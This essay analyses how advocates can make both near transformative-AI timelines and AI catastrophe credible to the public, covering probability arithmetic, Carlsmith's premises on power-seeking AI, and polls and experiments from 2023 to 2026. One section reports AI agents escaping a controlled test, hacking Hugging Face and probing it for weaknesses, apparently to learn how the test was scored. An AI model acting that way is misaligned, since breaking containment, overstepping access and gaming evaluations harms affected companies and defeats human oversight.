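# Persuading the public about transformative AI: making a near date and a catastrophe both credible

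## The two claims and why advocates make both

People who warn the public about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually make two claims together. The *timeline claim* is that transformative AI will or may well arrive soon, usually within about ten years. Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The *catastrophe claim* is that such AI could kill most or all of humanity, or permanently disempower it. Pollsters and experimenters have studied how the public responds to both claims. The results matter to advocates because a law or treaty to slow AI down would need public support.

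*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI; it would shorten the time between the first warning signs and systems that nobody can control. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, so it covers some outcomes in which people survive. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists permanent disempowerment and the judgement that it would be an existential catastrophe as separate claims. A listener can accept that disempowerment will happen and still doubt that it would be catastrophic.

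Many advocates say "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) where others say "transformative AI", and they do not all mean the same thing by it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) defined AGI for a survey as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Laboratories could have such a system for years before most people's lives changed much, so someone who hears "AGI by 2030" is judging a different forecast from someone who hears "a new industrial revolution by 2030".

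Some of the field's best-known researchers make these claims. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%. Campaign groups such as PauseAI argue for a halt. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build these systems, signed the 2023 statement that ranked extinction risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But Yann LeCun, who also won the Turing Award, thinks the probability of catastrophe is effectively zero.

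Rejection is common among less famous experts too. Of the 111 whom Field surveyed, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 43% that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The pattern in the answers is more useful. Respondents who doubted the date tended to hold other sceptical beliefs too, and respondents fell roughly into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. But the camps must disagree about more than the date. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, had 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants spend eight weeks examining the sources of their disagreement. Nine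 of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with strong records in general forecasting. The two groups differed sharply on the risk of catastrophe by 2100, even though that horizon leaves plenty of time for AI to arrive late.

A person can also hold one claim without the other. An investor who expects transformative AI in five years and expects it to go well accepts only the timeline claim. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) came close to making only the catastrophe claim. Its author, Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argued for a serious risk of catastrophe by 2070. He chose that date because many readers or their children should expect to live to see it, and he noted that his main arguments do not require AI to arrive in any particular period.

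Advocates make both claims to show that the problem is serious and urgent. Without a near date, a catastrophe competes with every other problem that can wait. But transformative AI arriving soon might be good news if people don't expect a catastrophe. How much an advocate needs each claim depends on what they are asking for.

| Request | Does it need the timeline claim? | Does it need the catastrophe claim? |
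|---|---|---|
| Immediate halt to building more capable AI | Yes; otherwise the halt can wait | Yes; lesser harms rarely justify so high a cost |
| Mandatory testing before release | No, if systems already on sale can do damage | No; serious but ordinary harm is enough |
| Long-term safety research | No; a later date gives the research more time to pay off | Yes, though only as a real possibility |
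| Retraining for workers | In a weak form: job losses soon, short of a new industrial revolution | No |

Of these requests, only a halt depends on both claims in their strongest form, and it would also require the greatest sacrifice. Some people want a halt for unrelated reasons, such as dislike of the companies, and need neither claim. A group that wants mandatory testing can argue for it without mentioning extinction. Whether it should depends partly on how making the two claims together affects people's belief in them.

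### The arithmetic of believing both

To put numbers on this, the catastrophe claim needs a small change. "Could" is a low bar: a person who gives catastrophe a 5% chance agrees that it could happen. So let T be the event that transformative AI arrives within ten years, and C the event that it does kill or permanently disempower most or all of humanity. The probability of both is

P(T and C) = P(T) × P(C | T),

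where P(C | T) means the probability of catastrophe on the supposition that the AI has arrived on time.

A listener who gives the near date a 70% chance, and catastrophe a 70% chance given that date, gives the two together a 49% chance. That listener can tell a pollster that each claim is probably true and, without contradiction, think it slightly more likely than not that they aren't both true. A more doubtful listener, who gives the date 30% and catastrophe 20% given the date, ends up at 6%.

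The catastrophe factor must be conditional on the AI arriving, because otherwise doubt about the date is counted twice. Suppose someone says there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years and a 30% chance that transformative AI arrives in that time. The catastrophe cannot happen without the AI, so the 20% already includes the doubt about arrival, and multiplying it by 30% wrongly gives 6%. The joint probability is 20%, and the conditional probability is 20/30, or about 67%, so this person thinks the AI is fairly unlikely to come soon but would probably be disastrous if it did. In conversation, "a 20% chance of catastrophe" could mean either the joint or the conditional probability.

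The factors are not independent either. A shorter timeline can raise P(C | T) because it leaves researchers less time to learn how to control transformative AI and governments less time to prepare. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that has long warned of extinction, holds a strong version of this view. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, a written exchange with Carlsmith, he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 77% but said he would give much better odds of avoiding one if AGI came after that year. Carlsmith makes a related point that if capabilities escalate very fast, the world gets less experience with small failures before it meets large ones. That could happen even if AI arrives late. A shorter timeline could also lower P(C | T), because the sooner the AI arrives, the more it will probably resemble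 today's systems, which researchers can already study.

Where the preparation effect dominates, evidence for a near date raises a listener's estimates of both the date's probability and the conditional risk. The 6% listener might come to believe that the date is 60% likely, with arrival probably early in the decade. If she also raises the conditional risk from 20% to 30% because so little time remains, her joint figure triples to 18%.

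Doubt about the date, however, removes less of the risk than one might infer from the joint figure. The same listener sees a 70% chance that transformative AI will not arrive within ten years. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of an eventual AI catastrophe in that case, she should add 7 points to her 6, for a total of 13%. More than half of that total comes from the case where the near date is wrong, so an advocate who spends the whole conversation defending the date is addressing the smaller part of the risk.

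A 6% risk of catastrophe can be enough to justify action. Households insure against fires that are much less likely. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a 6% chance with eight billion people alive means 480 million expected deaths. The usual rule is that a measure is worth taking when the reduction in probability, multiplied by the size of the loss, exceeds the cost. By that rule, a policy that cut the risk from 6% to 5% would save 80 million lives in expectation and could justify a very large expense.

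Two things limit this. The rule depends on the *reduction* in risk, so a large danger alone gives no reason to fund safety research to someone who thinks nobody yet knows how to make unbuilt systems safer. And many people refuse, sensibly in my...

view, to follow the rule down to one-in-a-billion chances, where a large enough imagined loss would justify almost anything. A 6% chance is nowhere near that territory.

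### Carlsmith's premises and the multi-step objection

Some writers split the argument much more finely. Carlsmith built his case around "APS" systems, which combine advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Such systems beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans to reach objectives, and they understand what gaining or losing power over people would involve. Carlsmith gave each of six premises a probability, assuming all the earlier ones hold.

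| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
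| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

His estimate, the product of his inputs, was about 5%, and he raised it to over 10% in May 2022. He asked readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. The product ranged from about 1% with low-end inputs to about 40% with high-end inputs.

The table's rows can be grouped into the two claims. The top row is a timeline claim with a long horizon, and the other five multiply to about 8%, which is Carlsmith's chance of catastrophe given the technology. Soares used three premises, giving 85% for the date and 95% for each of the other two, so his conditional figure is about 90%. This difference in the conditional figures accounts for almost the whole gap between Carlsmith's total of 5% and Soares's 77%. If they swapped their estimates for the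 date, Carlsmith's total would rise only to about 7% and Soares's would still be 59%.

Soares thought the format was partly to blame. People like to sound reasonably uncertain, so they give each step a probability near one half, and each added step then roughly halves the total. Three steps give 12.5%, and six give about 1.5%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between these, and Soares worried that it reflected the number of steps more than the state of the world. Critics call this the multi-stage fallacy. Soares suspected he had committed it too, because when he quickly filled in all six premises he got 69%, lower than his own three-premise answer.

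Invented numbers can illustrate the mechanism. Suppose a listener is evenly split between a gloomy picture of the world, in which each of six steps has a 90% chance, and another in which each has a 10% chance. Asked about any single step in isolation, she says 50%, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But the steps tend to happen together if the gloomy picture is right, so the correct chance of all six is half of 0.9⁶, or about 27%. She would reach that answer if she conditioned properly. Once the first step has happened, she should lean heavily towards the gloomy picture and give the second an 82% chance, but few people revise their estimates that much when they are only asked to suppose that a step has happened.

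Carlsmith anticipated this problem, warning in his report that readers may not fully imagine that earlier premises have come true, that extra premises tend to lower the final probability, and that catastrophe could happen even if some premise were false. He reran the argument with three premises and again got about 5%, but this is a weak check because he was already used to thinking in six and had tried to keep his answers consistent. He also restated the argument as a list of ways things could go well, whose combined probability came to 95%. Soares replied that any one of those ways would be enough for survival, so a longer list raises the total just as mechanically as extra premises lower it. He wanted to see survival presented as a chain of conditions that must all hold. If humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture, then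 moderate guesses of 50%, 75% and 60% give it a 22.5% chance of surviving.

Carlsmith replied in the same exchange that some arguments really are chains. The prediction that a man will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats him deserves a tiny probability, and splitting it into parts shows why. The survival chain, he said, depends on whether humanity needs all three links, which is far from certain. The case for catastrophe has at least two separate stages however anyone words it, because the AI has to be developed and people have to die as a result. He was somewhat inclined to link his trillion-dollar and disempowerment premises more tightly, which would raise his total.

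I... 

Soares is right that the bias exists, but his rule cannot show how large it is in a given case, and counting steps does not settle whether 8% or 90% is the better conditional estimate. The more practical lesson for public persuasion concerns *framing*, the choice of which aspect of an issue to put first and in what words. Describing the route to catastrophe step by step invites the audience to doubt each step, while describing everything that has to go right invites the same doubt about survival. Neither approach can reduce the argument to fewer than Carlsmith's two stages, the timeline claim and the catastrophe claim.

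### False, remote, or accepted and ignored

People who do nothing about these warnings can have quite different reasons. LeCun thinks the catastrophe claim is false, and only evidence or argument about how AI works could change his mind. The listener who gives the two claims together a 6% chance thinks they are possible but unlikely. More proof that they are possible won't persuade her, but she might respond to an argument that 6% is too low, or that it is high enough to act on.

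Many of the experts in Field's survey seem to hold views similar to hers. While 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both.

Some people accept both claims and carry on as before. They may see nothing useful to do, or they may care more about rent and hospitals. Opinion researchers use the term *salience* for how high people rank an issue among the problems they care about, as distinct from whether they agree with a statement about it. A poll that measures only agreement can't distinguish these people from full-time campaigners.

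## What polls say people already believe

Most polls on AI measure agreement, and they find a lot of it. About half of Americans expect extremely capable AI within a few years, and most say they are concerned that it could threaten human survival. So the public does not find the two claims implausible, at least once a pollster has raised them. It is harder to tell how firmly people hold these beliefs, because changing a few words in a question or adding an answer option can move the result by 20 points or more.

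### How soon people expect it

Many Americans expected advanced AI soon even before ChatGPT. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how likely "high-level machine intelligence" was to exist within 10, 20 and 50 years. *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of their report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines the term as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each one, which is close to transformative AI. The median respondent put the chance at 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. The public's pooled answers implied an even chance by 2026, 35 years earlier than the 2061 date implied by AI researchers' answers to a 2016 survey, pooled in the same way.

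The researchers were forecasting a harder target, machines better than all humans at all tasks. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this difference explained the 35-year gap, partly because a pilot survey with a different definition had also produced early dates. Respondents with computer science or engineering degrees were only a little more cautious than everyone else, with a median forecast of a 50% chance by 2028.

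Respondents gave even shorter timelines in the Sentience Institute's 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Their median forecast was two years for AGI and five years for both "human-level AI" and superintelligence. At the time, forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, expected AGI in 2032.

But the institute gave no definitions, so nobody knows what kind of AI those respondents had in mind. Anyone who took "general" to mean "can talk about anything" nearly had that in ChatGPT already, and could sensibly say two years. Without a definition, respondents may base their dates on whatever AI they have seen recently. Experienced forecasters' dates also depend on the wording. In a separate Metaculus question about a weaker kind of general AI, users expected it in 2026, six years before the stronger kind.

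A demanding definition can push answers the other way. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, asked a random sample of Swedish adults whether AI would lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans. Of the 1,026 people who took part between June and October 2024, 28.4% believed it would, and those who did tended to think it was more than 20 years away. "All types of jobs" includes plumbing and nursing, and someone can doubt that machines will do those jobs as well as humans while expecting them to do most office work within five years. The answer format also matters, because the Swedes could say only that AI would or would not lead to this. A person who saw a 40% chance would probably have said it would not, whereas Zhang and Dafoe would have recorded 40%.

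More puzzlingly, a larger share of the Swedes expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9%) than expected human-level machines. Perhaps they pictured a system that can outthink people but can't do manual work, or perhaps some of them were reporting what they feared rather than what they expected.

Many Americans expect advanced AI soon, even when a survey explains the terms. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025, that briefly described the key terms. Of the respondents, 49% expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. The institute is not a neutral sponsor, since it campaigns for limits on AI and organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month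 pause, but its results fit with earlier American surveys. An advocate who tells Americans that AGI could arrive by 2030 is therefore giving a later date than many of them already expect.

### How many expect a catastrophe

In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction within the next ten years and within the next fifty. After adjusting the answers to match the population, it estimated that 9% thought extinction at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. The ten-year question comes close to measuring how likely people think it is that the timeline and catastrophe claims are both true, though it leaves out permanent disempowerment. YouGov had recently asked a similar question without a time limit, and 44% had answered "very likely" or "somewhat likely". The two pollsters used different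 answer scales, which may explain part of the gap between their results. But Rethink Priorities used the same scale for both of its questions, so the drop from 22% to 9% suggests that many people who accept the catastrophe claim are thinking of a distant future.

Pollsters ask about concern more often than probability, though concern is vaguer. In 2023, 46% of YouGov's respondents were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities pointed out that such an answer could reflect how probable the outcome seems, how bad it would be, or how anxious the person feels. In the Sentience Institute's figures from the same year, 52% were concerned about the *possibility* that AI would end the human race, and 48% that AI was *likely* to cause human extinction. Someone who distinguished between those statements could easily accept one and reject the other, so a gap of only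 four points suggests that respondents don't parse the wording closely.

Rethink Priorities also looked for signs that people were hiding their fears. It asked respondents to guess what share of the public considered extinction within ten years at least moderately likely, on the theory that people will attribute to others a view they are embarrassed to admit. The average guess was 18%, twice the share of respondents who said they thought so themselves. Some may have been afraid of sounding unhinged, but people may also overestimate how alarmed others are.

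Several polls in the autumn of 2026 covered the dangers of AI. Three included questions about human survival: the poll Politico commissioned from Public First, a London research firm, described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026); the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026); and an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos survey reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and the Reuters/Ipsos poll in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covered harm short of extinction.

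| Poll | Dates, 2026 | Sample of US adults | Question, in paraphrase | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September | 2,064, online | How great is the risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS/YouGov, in CBS News | 16–18 September | 2,051 | Do you worry that AI will harm people by acting on its own? | Most do |
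| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | Four days to 20 September | 1,277, online | Have AI companies done enough to prevent serious harm to society? | 73% worry that they have not |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September | National | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | 9–13 October | 2,545, from a randomly recruited panel | How big is the risk that AI's growth leads to human extinction? | 33% high |

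About a third of Americans appear to treat extinction as a serious danger. Quinnipiac's headline figure was 73% and the ABC poll's was 33%, but the stronger answers to the three questions about survival were similar: 38% were very concerned, 37% thought the risk significant or the outcome almost certain, and 33% thought the risk high. Roughly another third of Americans will grant some danger if the question offers a milder answer. None of the three questions sets a deadline, and the 2023 results suggest that a ten-year limit would reduce all the figures considerably.

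Many of these people may not have loss of control in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS found the same order. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus can be very concerned about human survival without thinking much about AI escaping its developers' control.

Also, far fewer people see a high risk of extinction than of other dangers. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. The party gap on extinction is moderate by American standards, with 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans calling the risk high. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% on both the left and the right chose "almost certain" in Politico's poll.

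Comparing these results with older ones doesn't establish that concern has surged. The Future of Life Institute cites a YouGov poll from March 2025 in which 37% were concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race. That is lower than YouGov's 46% in 2023, assuming the wording stayed the same. Quinnipiac's 73% in 2026 isn't directly comparable with the 37%, because it comes from a different pollster and a different question. A threat to human survival is a much looser idea than the end of the human race.

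Comparing polls can mislead even when their questions look identical. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly. The Sentience Institute's figure in 2023 was 49%. But 19% of the institute's respondents were uncertain, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three speeds offered. Among people who gave an opinion, the shares were about 60% in the institute's poll and 65% in AP-NORC's, so roughly two-thirds of the apparent rise disappears.

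### The summer break-ins and what moved afterwards

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a controlled test and hacked into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to The Straits Times, neither company knew at first. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. Reports emerged in mid-September that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main attack.

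The break-in gave advocates a real case of AI systems doing serious damage that their makers had not intended, but it doesn't seem to have changed public opinion much. Quinnipiac asked the same question before and after it. In September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% thought the opposite, which Quinnipiac described as little changed from March. The Future of Life Institute gives Quinnipiac's figures for April 2025 as 44% more harm and 38% more good, so most of the growth in pessimism seems to have happened before the break-in.

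In September, 39% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the series began in March. But the September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If August's was similar, the margin on the difference between them is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, so sampling error alone could produce a 3-point rise.

The August poll was also taken after the break-in, though perhaps before many people had heard the details. Between August and September the news was mostly about warnings. An Anthropic researcher resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and the heads of major AI companies called for a slowdown. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed news of that call. If the 3-point rise is real, the warnings could explain it as well as the hacking could.

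The incident may still have changed opinion. A question about daily life is a poor way to detect the effect of an attack on a software company that many respondents had probably never heard of. Neither repeated question mentions extinction, so belief in the catastrophe claim could have risen without affecting the answers.

### What the choice of answers does

Ipsos conducted two of the autumn polls within a month of each other, with different results. In its September poll for Reuters, 39% called AI's impact on society negative, 11% called it positive, and the other half were unsure or didn't answer. In the October poll for ABC and the *Washington Post*, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, which left almost nobody undecided. Pessimists outnumbered optimists by more than three to one in September, but by about four to three in October. People without a settled view seem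 to lean towards "good" when a pollster presses them to choose, though the two samples also differed.

Answers also depend on how a poll describes AI. In early 2023 Monmouth University asked Americans about "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% expected more good than harm. A few months later, 48% did in a Rethink Priorities poll that offered more degrees of good and harm to choose from. Rethink Priorities suspected that Monmouth's phrase had made people imagine something hostile.

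The effects are largest for policies, and support for a halt is the easiest to inflate. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters from online panels in June 2026, before the break-in. When the choice was between no regulation and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 63% chose the ban. Only 21% chose it when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Apparently, most of the people who had picked the ban over no regulation wanted some control, and the ban was the only kind offered.

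The September polls fit that pattern. When Politico asked respondents to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the country had to develop it faster than China, and many hoped for medical discoveries.

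People also tend to agree with whatever a pollster proposes. The Sentience Institute found that 71% supported government regulation to slow AI development, but 37% said they opposed it when the question asked about opposition. Those shares add up to 108%, so at least 8 points come from the wording. Statements that combine two ideas make the problem worse. The AI Policy Institute reported that 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it, but respondents who accepted only one of those claims had no way to say so.

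### Agreement and salience

In all these questions, the pollster brings up AI first. AP-NORC found that about eight in ten adults thought keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about as many said the same of protecting workers, and most said it of the environment and economic growth. Respondents can rate one more thing "very important" without having to give up anything else.

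The newspaper also quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, whose first concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He brought up the film *Terminator*, in which machines turn on humanity, then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He would count as worried in a poll, but nothing in his answer suggests he would write to his senator.

Polls measure the salience of AI by comparing it with other issues. Some ask an open question and let people name any issue. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, discusses a Fox News poll from the previous month that asked about the country's most important issue this way. AI had no category of its own in the results, and only 1% of respondents gave an answer that Fox filed under "Other", so at most about 1% can have named AI. Other polls ask people to rank issues against each other.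 In a January survey by the polling firm Blue Rose, AI ranked outside the top 20, although it was gaining importance faster than any other issue.

In 2023 Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all about AI's effects in their daily lives, though it had no comparable figure for other issues. When it asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, about 4% picked AI and 42% picked nuclear war, so AI had little prominence at the time even among extinction threats.

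In the November 2026 midterm elections, opponents of data centres, the large computing sites that AI runs on, won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres helped shape key races as the Democrats took control of Congress. It also reports that pro-AI super PACs, which can spend without limit on campaigns, struggled to turn their money into victories.

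Surveys of voters disagree about how much any of this mattered:

- In the NBC exit poll, according to Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, 23% said data centres were crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% said they were a major factor.
- CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also has data centres as a major factor for over half of voters, but not as the most crucial issue.
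- Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, found AI at the very bottom of the things that drove people's votes, at 1%.

The difference probably comes from the format. Voters who rate each issue separately can call data centres, petrol prices and corruption all major factors, while those who have to say what drove their decision will usually name the economy. The top concerns in CNN's exit poll, as listed in The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026), were the economy (39%), democracy (32%), immigration (14%), health care (8%), foreign policy (4%) and crime (3%). These add up to 100%, so AI was probably not among the choices, and the poll cannot show how many voters would have picked it.

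A vote against a data centre isn't necessarily a vote about AI, either. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% of whom opposed data centres in their communities. When asked to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life (noise, for instance) and 10% the cost of water and electricity. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, argues that data centres stand for deeper fears, such as being replaced by AI. That may be true of some voters, but few say so unprompted.

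The researchers also found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after allowing for party and ideology. That makes the issue look politically useful, though it doesn't show that data centres changed anyone's vote. The results are also very weak evidence that people believe AI could cause a catastrophe, since a county's residents can reject a data centre because of their water supply and have no opinion on superintelligence.

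Voters can care about AI even if they rank other issues higher. When Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Legislators could reasonably conclude that most voters would welcome a law on AI. But outside the fights over local data centres, they have little evidence so far that they would lose their seats for failing to pass one.

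## Why a near date does not by itself create urgency

In the most direct test so far, a near date did not make people treat transformative AI as more pressing, although advocates who give one usually hope it will. Americans who read that AI would take jobs within two years were generally no more worried, and no more supportive of government action, than those who read that this would take 36 years.

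### An experiment with three dates

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran a survey experiment with 2,440 US adults, reported in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (*The Journal of Politics*, 2025). They randomly assigned participants to groups that received different texts and compared their answers. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to threaten jobs in many professions, from software engineering to nursing. Each of these groups saw a different date for this, either 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group received no timeline.

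Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about losing work and their support for several policies, including a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), limits on automation and money for retraining.

The three texts together modestly raised concern about unemployment caused by technology. Bringing the date forward generally had no additional effect. Readers predicted automation somewhat sooner, but *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), an account from Menon's university, UC Merced, describes their expectations as essentially unchanged. Support for all three policies did not change.

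Only the text dated 2060 significantly raised worry on its own. According to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, this was worry about losing a job within the next decade, which makes the result even odder. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable than an imminent upheaval. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Chance could also explain the pattern, since two texts can have nearly equal effects even when only one effect is statistically significant.

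If the four groups were the same size, each had about 610 people. Comparing two groups of that size gives roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread). So the experiment would probably have detected a moderate effect of the date, but could easily have missed a small one.

The policy result fits Zhang's earlier work. In three experiments described in Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019), she found that telling people about workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. The choice of policies does not seem to explain the lack of effect. Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) found in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* that people who worry about new technology at work want to slow it down and show little extra demand for compensation.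 Menon and Zhang also asked about limiting automation, however, and support for that did not rise either.

A warning without a date has had more effect when people were asked a more general question. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a fictitious politician's statement that automation and AI would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, with a promise to protect workers. The statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64% in the control group. Support for regulation, redistribution and education rose only slightly, and by similar amounts whether people had read a pessimistic, optimistic or balanced statement. People can apparently become more convinced that politicians should act without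 deciding which policies they want, so an experiment that asks only about particular policies may miss part of the effect.

Stated support is also a poor guide to action. Almost 43% of Battiston and colleagues' respondents said they intended to sign a petition on the subject, but around 3% of the sample signed one.

Menon and Zhang measured support for policies, whereas advocates want an early date to make people feel that action is urgent. Someone who favours retraining might want it by next year after reading the 2026 text, and by 2050 after reading the 2060 text, yet report the same support both times. To measure urgency, a survey would have to ask how soon the government should act, or what people would give up to make it act sooner.

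A near date may not affect the urgency of extinction in the same way as that of job loss. A government can compensate workers after they lose their jobs, so waiting to see what happens is reasonable for many people. Nobody can respond to extinction afterwards, which ought to make its date matter more. But most people have a fair idea of what unemployment is like, and if a near date can't make a familiar harm more pressing, it may do even less for extinction, which nobody has experienced.

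The experiment's age also matters, because a forecast of mass automation by 2026 may have sounded absurd in March 2024. People might receive a two-year forecast differently after the break-in at Hugging Face. Real warnings with dates have also become common since the experiment. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that within five years half of entry-level office jobs could disappear and unemployment could reach 10–20%. Free Systems, which cites his warning, argued in May 2026 that the real political backlash had not yet started. That fits the experiment, but we can't know how Americans would have reacted if they had never heard Amodei's warning.

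### Exponential growth bias

Some advocates think people fail to grasp how fast AI is improving. *Exponential growth bias* is the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by repeated multiplication, usually by assuming its growth is closer to a straight line.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a doubling time of seven months for AI capabilities. Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that this task length doubles at that rate. After a year it can do tasks of about 3.3 hours. Someone who expects the same 2.3-hour gain every year will predict tasks of about 12 hours after five years. Continued doubling gives about 380 hours, or more than two months of full-time work. The straight-line forecast, though correct after one year, is too low by a factor of about 30 after five.

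In classic experiments published in 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people series of numbers that grew exponentially and asked them to extrapolate. Often two-thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, cite later work that found the same underestimation even in highly educated people who knew about the bias.

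They also apply it to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI speeds up AI research. They think readers without a feel for exponential growth dismiss the story as unrealistic. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) makes a similar case, citing Albert Bartlett, who called the inability to understand the exponential function humanity's greatest weakness. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* says only that AI "may be another example".

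These writers assume that a general finding also applies to beliefs about AI. An experimenter could test this by giving people the record of AI's past performance, asking them to extend it, and checking whether those who underestimate the most also expect transformative AI latest. A stronger test would be to correct the error in a random half of the sample and see whether the dates they expected or their level of worry changed.

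The polls give some reason to doubt that the bias explains much. If the public extrapolated in straight lines and experts didn't, the public should expect advanced AI later than experts do, but Americans have generally given earlier dates. The bias could still affect what people expect after advanced AI arrives. Someone might believe that human-level AI will arrive by 2030 but feel little alarm, because she has no intuition for an intelligence explosion and pictures slow improvement from then on.

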